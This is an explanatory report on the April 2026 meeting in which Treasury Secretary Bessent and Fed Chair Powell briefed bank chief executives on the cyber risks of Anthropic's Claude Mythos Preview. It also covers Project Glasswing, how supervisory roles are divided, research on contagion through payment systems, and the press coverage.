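# Bessent and Powell's April 2026 meeting with bank chief executives about Claude Mythos

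## The model, the officials and the banks

On Tuesday 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), met chief executives of the largest US banks at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. They discussed Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced the same day. Anthropic was withholding the model from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) first reported the meeting later that week, citing unnamed people familiar with it. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* followed with an account from its own sources. Neither the Treasury nor the Fed has published a record of the discussion. Two weeks later, Senator Pete Ricketts asked Kevin Warsh,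 the nominee to succeed Powell, how the Fed would prepare for such AI risks.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a bank buys the software for its online service from an outside supplier. When a customer asks for a statement, the program receives an account number and should check that it belongs to the person who has logged in, but on one seldom-used screen the programmers forgot the check. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It does no harm until someone works out how to use it, perhaps by writing a script that logs in as an ordinary customer, tries millions of account numbers and saves every statement that comes back. The script is an exploit. The supplier's corrected version of the program, with the check added, is a patch, and it protects only the banks that install it.

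As long as the supplier doesn't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and has no patch. The Federal Reserve's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025), an annual report to Congress, distinguishes zero-days from "n-day" vulnerabilities, which have a patch that some users have not yet applied. N-days can be just as useful to a thief. The report notes that attackers analyze patches to learn what they repair, which often shortens the time between the patch and the first attacks. In the example, anyone who compared the old program with the new one would find the missing check immediately, and a bank that tested the patch for a month before installing it would be exposed throughout. So a tool that speeds up the search for flaws, or the writing of exploits, puts pressure on banks even when the software's maker has already released a patch.

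### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos is a general-purpose language model in the same family as the Claude assistant that the public uses. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, attributes its security skills to general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, other developers should expect their models to gain similar skills as they get better at programming, whether or not the developers intend it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), likewise predicts that such capabilities will soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. It also reports that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating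 system and web browser.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the announcement, says the company kept the model from the public "largely" because of the model's cyber skills, which can help attackers as well as defenders. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling severe risks from its models. Anthropic therefore made the decision at its own discretion, rather than to meet a requirement it had already set itself.

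Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a limited release so that defenders could use Mythos first. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but fuzzing later became a standard tool of defence. The researchers expect language models to go the same way in the long run, but they think attackers could come out ahead in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), from the same team, explain more specifically that they worried Mythos could turn vulnerabilities into working components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack.

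How useful a head start is depends on how fast people can fix what the model finds. By the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered, according to Carlini and colleagues. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic paid human specialists to confirm the most serious findings before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with reports.

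Anthropic gave defenders that first turn through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them in the announcement. Participants could run Mythos on their own systems and on open-source code, but only for security work. For example, they could have it check source code for flaws, probe finished programs whose source code they lacked, or attempt a trial break-in. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

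JPMorgan, the largest US bank, was the only bank among the named partners. Anthropic wrote that many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, but did not say which. JPMorgan therefore had, or would soon have, direct access to the system that officials were warning its competitors about. Banks outside the programme could still benefit by installing patches for flaws that Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed, but they could not use Mythos to look for flaws in software they had written themselves.

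By June the programme's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

### What the Treasury and the Fed do

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the announcement. Several government agencies with quite different powers are responsible for the security of banks.

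The Treasury is the lead federal agency for the security of the financial sector, officially called the Sector Risk Management Agency. The U.S. Treasury's *Roles and Responsibilities of the Sector Risk Management Agency* (2024) describes this work as mostly bringing people together and sharing information. The department chairs the committee through which financial regulators deal with threats to infrastructure. It also recommends protective measures, briefs banks on threats, sometimes with classified material, and nominates people in the industry for the security clearances they need to hear it. The office that leads this work had a staff of about 30 in 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, but the department's coordinating role does not include inspecting banks' computers.

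The Fed writes rules and guidance for banks. Its examiners also inspect banks on a continuing basis and can issue formal findings that a bank must address promptly. For the eight largest and most connected US banks, the Fed examines cybersecurity jointly with the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or coordinates its reviews with theirs. Its supervisors also talk to large banks every month about emerging threats. A bank must tell its main federal regulator about a significant computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. The three agencies can also examine some of the technology companies that serve banks.

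Besides supervising banks, the Fed operates several payment services, including Fedwire, which handles large, immediate transfers between banks. It sets security requirements for every institution that connects to these services. Powell therefore came to the meeting as head of an institution that examines the banks and would itself be in difficulty if one of them stopped paying. In a July 2025 list for Congress of ways criminals might use AI against the financial sector, the Fed included more convincing phishing messages, cloned voices that could defeat telephone checks, and help with writing malicious software, but not the discovery of unknown flaws by AI.

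### Why one outage can spread

Bloomberg reported that all the banks Bessent and Powell summoned were "systemically important", a term regulators use for a bank whose failure or long outage could harm the wider financial system. The *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) contains 29 banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, draws up the list with the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, based partly on each bank's size, complexity and number of ties to other institutions. The eight American members, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), are Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo; the 2025 list has the same membership.

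These banks must hold more capital than others, keep plans for an orderly wind-down and meet higher standards of risk management. The first two requirements deal mainly with losses. Capital lets a bank absorb a loss and stay solvent, but it does not restore a failed payments system. An otherwise healthy bank can cause trouble if it cannot send money for a day.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a paper by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates how an attack on one bank would affect others. It uses records of actual Fedwire payments to simulate an attack that leaves one bank able to receive money but unable to send any for a full day. Money builds up at that bank, and other banks that were counting on its payments to cover their own run short. The paper counts a bank as impaired if its reserves, the money it keeps at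 the Fed, end the day far enough below their usual level. When the attacked bank was one of the five most active in the network, only about 6% of other institutions became impaired on average, but they were often very large and together held about 38% of the remaining banks' assets.

That baseline assumes that nobody reacts. If banks hold back their own payments out of fear, the share of banks in difficulty rises only slightly, but the withheld payments approach one day's US economic output. Duration matters more, as the average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. The paper uses this shortfall as a guide to how much money the Fed might have to inject. An attacker who chooses the worst date for a particular large bank also does considerably more damage than one who strikes at random.

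An attack can also spread through suppliers, because banks that rarely deal with one another may rent the same software. Eisenbach and colleagues used confidential regulatory lists of suppliers' clients and assumed that all the clients of one supplier went down together. When the supplier had several large and medium-sized bank customers, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired on average. This result bears most directly on Mythos, since a single zero-day in a widely used product exposes everyone who runs it. All these figures come from a simulation of attacks that succeed completely, and they don't measure how likely such an attack is. "Impaired" means short of cash at the end of the day, which is much less serious than bankrupt.

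Actual incidents have been milder but have followed the same paths. Chang and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, cite a November 2023 ransomware attack on the US operations of the Chinese bank ICBC, which hampered its trading in US government debt and briefly affected the whole market. They also cite the theft of data from more than two thousand organisations, many of them financial, through a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending files. They put the total cost of those thefts at more than $10 billion.

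### The administration's dispute with Anthropic

The administration that gave the warning was in court against Anthropic, the company that made the model. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about systemic risk and unrelated to that dispute. Bessent was involved in the dispute, but Powell was not.

The quarrel began over Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced on 27 February 2026 that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 2 March Bessent wrote on X that the Treasury was "terminating all use of Anthropic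 products" at Trump's direction. Both Salcedo's *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (2026) and AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026) quote the post. A spokesman told FedScoop that the Treasury had mostly used Claude Code, a programming tool, for its software developers.

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect government systems from sabotage and infiltration. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from working when the military needed it. This objection did not concern Mythos's ability to break into software, so the designation is not evidence either way about the danger to banks. The designation also did not prevent JPMorgan from using Mythos on its own systems, because the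 Pentagon's ban on contractors using Anthropic's products applied only to their work for the department.

On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked one of Hegseth's orders, finding that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 8 April, the day after the meeting, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to hear the case quickly. The California ruling still blocked plans for a wider government ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It is unclear whether Treasury staff had resumed using Claude in the meantime. The Washington court upheld the Pentagon's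 designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

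## When the meeting took place and who attended

Powell met Bessent and seven bank chief executives at the Treasury from 8:00 to 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, according to the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026). The seven were Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Robin Vince of BNY (Bank of New York Mellon), Ronald O'Hanley of State Street and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley.

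The calendar entry gives no subject and doesn't mention Anthropic, Mythos or cybersecurity, so it can be connected with the meeting in the press reports only by comparing the details. The date, the building, the two hosts and five of the guests all match, and Powell had no other appointment with a group of bankers that day. Reg Report's *Fed reports meeting between Powell and Trump, the first disclosed this year* (2025) explains that the Fed publishes the chair's calendar about two months late. Journalists therefore could not have made this comparison in April, and relied on people who knew about the meeting.

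### The guest list

Bloomberg's sources named only five of the seven executives: the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. The Financial Times's sources named the same five, according to a Romanian summary of its report, Știrile ProTV's *Alertă în SUA*. Other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg's list, so its frequent appearance is not further evidence that only five attended. Bloomberg wrote that the executives "include" those five, which does not rule out others.

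The two missing names were Vince and O'Hanley. The public knows their banks less well than the other five because much of the banks' work is holding and processing securities for other investors.

With Vince and O'Hanley added, the guests were the heads of every member of the Financial Services Forum except JPMorgan. The Forum is the advocacy group of the eight largest US banks, and many of the executives were in Washington that week for one of its meetings. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Acting Chairman's Calendar April 2025* (2025) lists all eight members, and they are the same eight American banks that international regulators classify as systemically important. We can't tell from the guest list whether Bessent chose these banks for their importance or because their leaders were nearby, since the names would have been the same either way.

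Officials invited JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, but he was unable to attend, according to CBS News. One of CNBC's sources said Dimon was the only head of a major bank who couldn't come. None of these reports gives a reason. As a partner in Project Glasswing, JPMorgan had less need of a briefing than the others. Nine people were at the meeting, according to Powell's calendar, which does not list anyone from JPMorgan in Dimon's place. It also doesn't list any other regulator, anyone from Anthropic, or any staff, although many of Powell's other entries that month include the words "and staff".

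A calendar is a weak record in some respects because it shows only the time set aside and the people expected. Dimon's absence from the list suggests that the Fed wrote or corrected the entry after the replies came in, which would make it a more reliable guide to attendance. But it might still list a guest who dropped out that morning, and there is no second source for Vince's and O'Hanley's attendance. The meeting may also have run past its scheduled half hour, since Powell's next appointment was at 10:15.

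A matching entry from the Treasury would help, but Bessent's calendar for April 2026 does not appear to be public. The calendars of an earlier secretary, Steven Mnuchin, came out through the watchdog group American Oversight. Its *Treasury Secretary Mnuchin's Calendars* (2021) covers appointments from February 2017, but the group received the first of those records in November 2018. If Bessent's calendar comes out the same way, it may take a while.

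The administration did confirm the meeting through Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, who discussed it on Fox News on 10 April. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury, along with Jay Powell". His account matches the calendar on the location and both hosts, and it suggests that the meeting was Bessent's initiative.

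### Six hours before the announcement

The meeting almost certainly came before Anthropic announced Mythos that day. Anthropic (2026) gave the date of its announcement but not the hour. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026), Fortune's launch story, is timestamped 2:00 p.m. Eastern. Newsquawk's *Anthropic rolls out cyber AI models days after source code leak* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times's launch story, is timestamped 6:00 p.m. with no time zone. If that is Universal Time, it is also 2:00 p.m. in Washington.

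The bankers had probably left the Treasury more than five hours before the public learned of Anthropic's plans. News stories can lag behind events, but the announcement could have come before the meeting only if Fortune reported it at least six hours late. That seems unlikely, since Fortune had itself revealed the model's existence.

Bessent and Powell must have known about Mythos before the announcement, though some coverage suggests that they called in the banks in response to it. The Hill's *Bessent summons bank executives over Anthropic cyber risk* (2026) describes officials discussing security concerns "in the wake of" the new model, and AFP's *Powell, Bessent meet with US bank chiefs over Anthropic AI cyber threat* (2026) calls the model "newly unveiled". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection" of the talks between Anthropic and the government.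 The order of events makes that more likely, but "undoubtedly" is too strong because officials could also have read about Mythos in the newspapers.

In March, Fortune reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left public. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, and as the first of a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies then fell 5% to 11%, according to Nolan's launch story. So the bank chiefs may well have heard of Mythos before the meeting. Unless Anthropic had briefed them privately, they would not yet have seen its safety document or its terms for limited access.

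### From the first briefings to the first reports

The main events, in Washington time, ran as follows.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Fortune reports the existence of Mythos |
| Before 7 April, exact dates unknown | Anthropic briefs US officials on the model |
| About a week before the release | Vice President JD Vance and Bessent question technology executives by phone |
| Probably the evening of 6 April | Bank chiefs at a dinner learn that they are wanted at the Treasury |
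| 7 April, 8:00 a.m. | Bessent and Powell meet seven of them |
| 7 April, about 2:00 p.m. | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 9 April | The first press reports of the meeting appear |
| 10 April | Hassett confirms the meeting on television |

The dates of Anthropic's briefings are the least certain. An Anthropic official told CNBC that the company had been in ongoing talks with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing AI models. Nolan cites an Axios report that Anthropic privately warned top officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic also briefed "key industry stakeholders" before the release. None of these accounts names the Treasury or the Fed among those briefed, so it is unclear whether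 Bessent and Powell heard about the model directly from Anthropic or through other parts of the government.

Before the bank meeting, and about a week before Mythos's release, Bessent and Vance held a call with technology executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Participants included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the heads of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

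TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, a later account, adds Elon Musk to the list and places the call in April. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* places it in the week before the release. If both are right, the call took place in the first few days of April. TheWrap also reports that a White House briefing on Mythos had increased Vance's concern, and that he told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." Neither Reuters nor TheWrap mentions a banker on the call.

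Officials called the bank chief executives to the Treasury at short notice, while they were at a dinner early in the week, according to one of CNBC's sources. A source told Reuters that most of them were already in Washington for other meetings when the invitations went out. Neither account gives the day of the dinner, but the meeting began at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, so the dinner was probably on Monday 6 April and the executives had perhaps twelve hours' warning.

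Powell spoke privately to two bank chiefs at around the same time. On Monday at 5:30 p.m. he had a 15-minute call with Vince, who was expected at the Treasury the next morning. On Tuesday at 10:15, less than two hours after the meeting was due to end, he had another 15-minute call, with Bill Demchak of PNC, a large bank that doesn't belong to the Forum. The calendar gives no subject for either call. The first may have been preparation for the meeting and the second a way of passing on the warning, but Powell regularly spoke to individual bank chiefs, and the calls may have had nothing to do with Mythos. He also called Pick on 14 April and, according to the May edition of the Federal Reserve's *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026), met Solomon for 40 minutes on 5 May.

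News outlets did not report the meeting for two days. Reuters credits Bloomberg with the first report, on Thursday 9 April, while CNBC credits both Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Reuters had two sources of its own that Thursday, and CNBC and The Hill also spoke to people familiar with the meeting, so the story did not depend on Bloomberg's sources alone even before the Fed released the calendar.

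### How urgent the meeting was

News outlets described the half-hour meeting differently. Bloomberg wrote that Bessent and Powell "summoned" Wall Street's leaders to an "urgent" meeting. PYMNTS's *Bessent, Powell Summon Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) called it an "emergency meeting". CNBC called it a "special gathering", and AFP described it as an extra session on the sidelines of one already scheduled.

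The milder descriptions fit the circumstances better, since at least some of the executives were already in Washington. The Hill says "several" were, Bloomberg "many" and Reuters "most", while CNBC's account implies that all of them were. None of these outlets reports that anyone travelled to the city because of Mythos.

The Forum's members also come to Washington largely to meet officials. On the morning of 3 April 2025, representatives of all eight banks met the acting chairman of the FDIC. The same day, their chief executives questioned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the tariffs President Trump had announced the day before. Schroeder (2025) reported the Lutnick meeting for Reuters and quoted a Forum spokesperson as saying that the executives "meet regularly with policymakers". Members met the FDIC's acting chairman again that September, according to the FDIC's *Acting Chairman's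 Calendar September 2025* (2025). Powell attended a closed-door Forum gathering in July 2024 to discuss capital rules, and Fortune (2024) described such contact as not unusual.

The April 2026 meeting was unusual for its short notice. Officials added it to the executives' schedules with about a night's notice, and both Treasury Secretary Bessent and Fed Chair Powell attended at eight in the morning. Plausibly, they knew when Anthropic would make its announcement and wanted to speak to the banks first. The meeting can therefore fairly be called urgent, and Hassett also spoke of "a sense of urgency".

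"Emergency" is harder to defend because it suggests a crisis already under way. None of these reports mentions an attack on a bank, and Bessent had been asking technology companies about the same kind of danger for days. "Summoned" is accurate in that a bank chief would not lightly refuse an invitation from the Treasury secretary and the head of the bank's own supervisor. Still, Dimon missed the meeting, and none of the reports mentions a consequence for JPMorgan. Vance and Bessent questioned the technology executives by phone, and they might well have done the same with the bankers if the Forum had met in another week.

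## What was said: unnamed sources and public statements

Of the nine people expected to attend, only Bessent and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs appear to have spoken publicly about the meeting since. Nearly everything else known about the conversation comes from anonymous sources, who described the meeting's purpose and some of the officials' advice but did not quote anyone.

### What the sources told reporters

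Bloomberg explained the meeting's purpose in its first story. A follow-up, which Insurance Journal also ran as *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), has the most detail about the discussion.

| Outlet | Who told it | What they said about the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, first story | People familiar with the matter | Officials wanted banks to know about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models, and to be taking precautions |
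| Bloomberg follow-up, in Insurance Journal | People familiar with the matter | Banks should take Mythos seriously and use it to find their own flaws; officials raised no specific threat to banks |
| Reuters | One of its sources | Officials wanted banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to be defending their systems |
| CNBC | People familiar with the matter | The subject was Mythos and its possible cyber risks |
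| CBS News | Unnamed sources | The subject was the cybersecurity risks of Mythos |
| Financial Times | Unnamed sources | Nothing on what was discussed, according to Știrile ProTV |

The Bloomberg and Reuters accounts of the meeting's purpose both mention models similar to Mythos, so officials apparently expected the danger to extend beyond one company's product. But the accounts are so alike that they could come from the same person, or from two people repeating an agreed line. Kevin Hassett's confirmation is stronger evidence because he gave it under his own name. According to Reuters, he told Fox News that Bessent "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them".

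"People familiar with the matter" may not have been at the Treasury that morning. A bank chief who heard the warning would probably have told security staff, lawyers and press officers, any of whom could have talked to a reporter. Fox News, for instance, confirmed Brian Moynihan's attendance through someone who knew his schedule but may not have known what Powell said to him.

The advice to use Mythos is more surprising than the warning about it, because Bessent had announced five weeks earlier that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic's products. The advice follows from Anthropic's argument for giving defenders a head start. But JPMorgan was the only bank among the company's named partners, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, missed the meeting. The seven chief executives who attended ran banks that might not have had the model yet.

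Insurance Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that within days of the meeting Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos internally, and that other large institutions had access or expected it shortly. The sources did not say whether any of the four already had the model on 7 April or whether officials helped them get it. Such help would mean the meeting led to something more practical than a warning, but no outlet has reported it.

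The Wall Street Journal separately reported that officials told the banks to prepare for Mythos and review their digital security thoroughly, according to a one-sentence summary in The American Bazaar. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, though here officials asked the banks for somewhat more than awareness. The summary doesn't show how the Journal got its information.

None of these outlets reports that officials named a flaw in any bank's systems, gave an order, set a deadline or asked the banks to report back. Bloomberg's sources said that officials raised no specific threat, but the outlets don't otherwise say whether any of these things happened. The Treasury can brief bankers on classified material, and a source who had heard any would have had good reason to leave it out. An order would have been harder to hide, because hundreds of people at seven banks would have had to carry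 it out. The officials therefore probably gave general advice and left the details to the banks. None of the accounts includes what the bankers said in reply.

Some later retellings contain mistakes. American Banker's *'AI is our friend'* places the meeting at the White House and includes Anthropic executives among the participants. Hassett, Powell's calendar and the first press reports all put it at the Treasury, and the calendar lists nobody from Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* includes JPMorgan among the banks advised at the meeting, although Dimon was absent and the calendar lists no one in his place. American Banker's error, if it is one, matters more because Anthropic's presence would have made the meeting partly a briefing by the company on its own product, whereas the other reports describe a warning from two officials.

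The Bloomberg sources who saw Powell's presence as a sign of systemic concern, unrelated to the dispute with Anthropic, were giving their own interpretation and didn't claim that anyone had said so at the meeting. Their view is plausible, since the Fed supervises these banks and had no part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Powell also had little reason to do the administration a political favour. Three weeks later he publicly criticised its "legal attacks" on the Fed, shortly after prosecutors closed a criminal investigation that he had cited as a reason for staying on the Fed's board. Still, his presence is better evidence of his own concerns than of Bessent's, and people close to the meeting may have wanted it to look apolitical.

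### The banks' warnings about Fedwire

In late June, Semafor published a different explanation of Bessent's interest. In *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, Mueller (2026) reported that Bessent sought a larger role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable. This infrastructure included the Fed's "payment rails", the systems that carry money from one bank to another. Mueller cited unnamed people familiar with those talks. The Treasury did not comment, and the Fed referred Semafor to the Treasury.

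Banks had raised similar concerns long before Mythos, and had worked with the Treasury and the Fed for years on other ways to send money if the usual systems failed. Mythos and other advanced models added pressure in the spring. The few private systems can't carry all the transactions. The Treasury also moves its own money through the Fed's systems, so a failure would affect Bessent's department directly.

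Mueller reports that Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers, worth more than $283 trillion, in the first quarter of 2026. The average was 886,695 transfers a day. Over the quarter's 61 business days, the total value works out to about $4.6 trillion a day, or a little over $5 million per transfer. The Fed's payments arm gave a similar figure, more than $4.7 trillion a day, in a July 2025 announcement on Business Wire.

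The $4.6 trillion figure counts every Fedwire transfer in a day, so the same money can appear several times as it passes from bank to bank. If Fedwire went down for a day, most of the payments would arrive late rather than never. The danger is the chain of missed payments that the New York Fed economists simulated by stopping just one bank from sending money while Fedwire kept running. If Fedwire failed, every bank that relies on it would be in trouble at once, and an attacker would not need to get into any of them.

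Semafor's account offers evidence about Bessent's motive, not a record of the meeting. Mueller says only that the April meeting was held to discuss the risks of Mythos, and nobody has reported that Fedwire came up there. The article dates the start of Bessent's more active role only to "earlier this year". If the banks' warnings came before 7 April, some of the bank chiefs may have heard their own concern repeated to them. If the warnings came later, they can't explain why he called the meeting.

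The banks also had a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of the payment systems. A growing number of nonbank companies use the Fed's systems, and the banks have warned that this could also put the systems at risk. The warning may be correct, but it would also help the banks keep competitors out. Bessent's remarks that week don't make clear what first got him involved. At the Economic Club of New York he called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" and said he thought about AI every day.

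### What officials said in April

The Treasury did not answer questions from Bloomberg, Reuters or CNBC for their first reports, but a spokesman gave CBS News a statement. He said an interagency task force, led by the White House and including the Treasury, was working with industry on the "first phases of a plan" to protect the country. He added that the Treasury planned "additional coordination meetings" with regulators and institutions on these developments and "a host of other issues".

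The passages CBS quotes don't mention Mythos, Anthropic or the bank chiefs. The word "additional" suggests that the Treasury regarded the 7 April meeting as one of a series, and the reference to a plan suggests that the government had begun preparing before the story broke. The spokesman did not say what the plan contained. A Canadian finance ministry spokesperson was a little more open about a similar meeting that Friday, confirming to Reuters that officials and bank executives had discussed cybersecurity and that Anthropic's new model was among the topics.

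Hassett said on Fox that day that the administration was taking every step to keep people safe, including "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release" of Mythos "until our officials have figured everything out", as Bloomberg quotes him. By his account, Anthropic had made a commitment to the government, and officials would decide when it ended.

Anthropic's own account supports only part of Hassett's version. The company was keeping Mythos from the public and had briefed officials beforehand. But it presented withholding the model as its own choice, meant to give defenders a head start before other developers produced similar models. Its deadline therefore depended on its competitors' progress, and it did not mention waiting for officials to be ready. Anthropic had no immediate comment for Bloomberg's story.

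A private understanding is still possible. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court and might not have wanted to publicize one, but Hassett had an obvious interest in claiming some credit for the company's caution. Later events make a lasting agreement less likely. By late June, Commerce Department export controls had taken Mythos and Fable, its consumer equivalent, offline, and Anthropic was negotiating to bring them back, according to Mueller. If Anthropic had agreed to wait for the government's approval, officials should not have needed export controls, unless they approved the release and then changed their minds.

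Hassett was not on the list for the meeting, so he was probably relying on what others had told him. Bessent said little at first. In an interview at a Semafor event on 13 April, he mentioned coordinating with banks on AI-related cyber risks, but Morley's *Bessent* (2026), a Newsmax report on the interview, has only a few words on the subject and is mostly about immigration, the economy and the Fed.

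### What the bankers said

The largest banks publish their quarterly results in mid-April, when analysts can question their executives. On 13 April, Goldman's David Solomon took a question about the meeting. According to Banking Dive, he said that the chief executives had been in Washington for a regular gathering of the Financial Services Forum, and that the group had met the Treasury about cyber risk before. Goldman had Mythos and was working closely with Anthropic.

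Solomon said Goldman was "hyper-aware" of what the new models could do and, with help from the government and the models' developers, was adding to its defences and speeding up its investment in them. Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) mentioned these efforts after the officials' warning in its opening sentence, which could suggest that Goldman was reacting to the warning. Solomon described the spending as part of work already under way. A chief executive addressing investors has good reason to sound prepared, and he did not disclose what Bessent or Powell had said. His remarks confirm that the meeting took place and make it sound less exceptional than the early headlines did.

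Estrada (2026) writes in *Citi’s new CFO touts AI gains as bank posts record $24.6 billion* that Citigroup's chief financial officer, Gonzalo Luchetti, declined to comment on Jane Fraser's reported meeting with Bessent and Powell, but called AI a new and evolving kind of threat that would require the bank to keep adapting. In the transcript that Citi (2026) published, the first eleven analysts to ask questions covered acquisitions, capital rules, private credit and other business matters. Only two mentioned AI, one as a way to reduce staff and the other as possible competition for the bank's store-branded credit cards.

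American Banker quoted Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley as saying on 15 April that if Mythos was raising the risk for everyone, "we do need to get our gloves up". He did not describe the meeting. He also said that his bank was using a test version of the model, although a spokesperson said the bank was not in the group of more than 40 organisations to which Anthropic had given access. The American Banker article quotes Moynihan only on using AI to cut work and jobs at Bank of America. Dimon, who had missed the meeting, told analysts that the banks as a whole were "rather well-protected".

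These remarks show that bank leaders were taking the model seriously within eight days of the meeting, but not how much of that was due to Bessent and Powell. By then the bankers could have read Anthropic's own warnings, and several were already testing Mythos.

### Powell's last press conference as chair

Powell held his last press conference as chair on 29 April. Rev's full transcript, *Powell Press Conference 4/29/26* (2026), does not mention Mythos, AI-assisted attacks or the bank chiefs, and neither does the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

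None of the 17 journalists who questioned Powell raised the subject. They included reporters from Bloomberg, the Financial Times, Reuters and CBS News, all of which had covered the meeting. The 17 mostly asked about interest rates, oil prices and his decision to remain on the Fed's board. He came closest to AI when he mentioned the "apparently insatiable demand for data centers" as a reason for strong business investment.

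Powell's silence about the meeting at the press conference is weak evidence of how seriously he took the warning. The Fed holds these press conferences to explain its interest rate decisions, and the other news that day was Powell's own future. But his silence leaves the public without his account of a meeting he jointly led, and Fed spokespeople had already declined to comment in April. He told the journalists that he planned to keep a low profile as a governor once his term as chair ended on 15 May.

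### Bessent in May and November

Bessent gave his fullest public description of the meeting on 3 May, on the Fox programme *Sunday Morning Futures*. He said it was "less dramatic" than it had seemed and was meant to make sure large financial institutions were ready for AI-driven threats, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. This matches what the unnamed sources had said about precautions. He also said there had been a "step change" in one model's power over the past month and that he expected other companies to follow, which is close to the sources' point about similar models.

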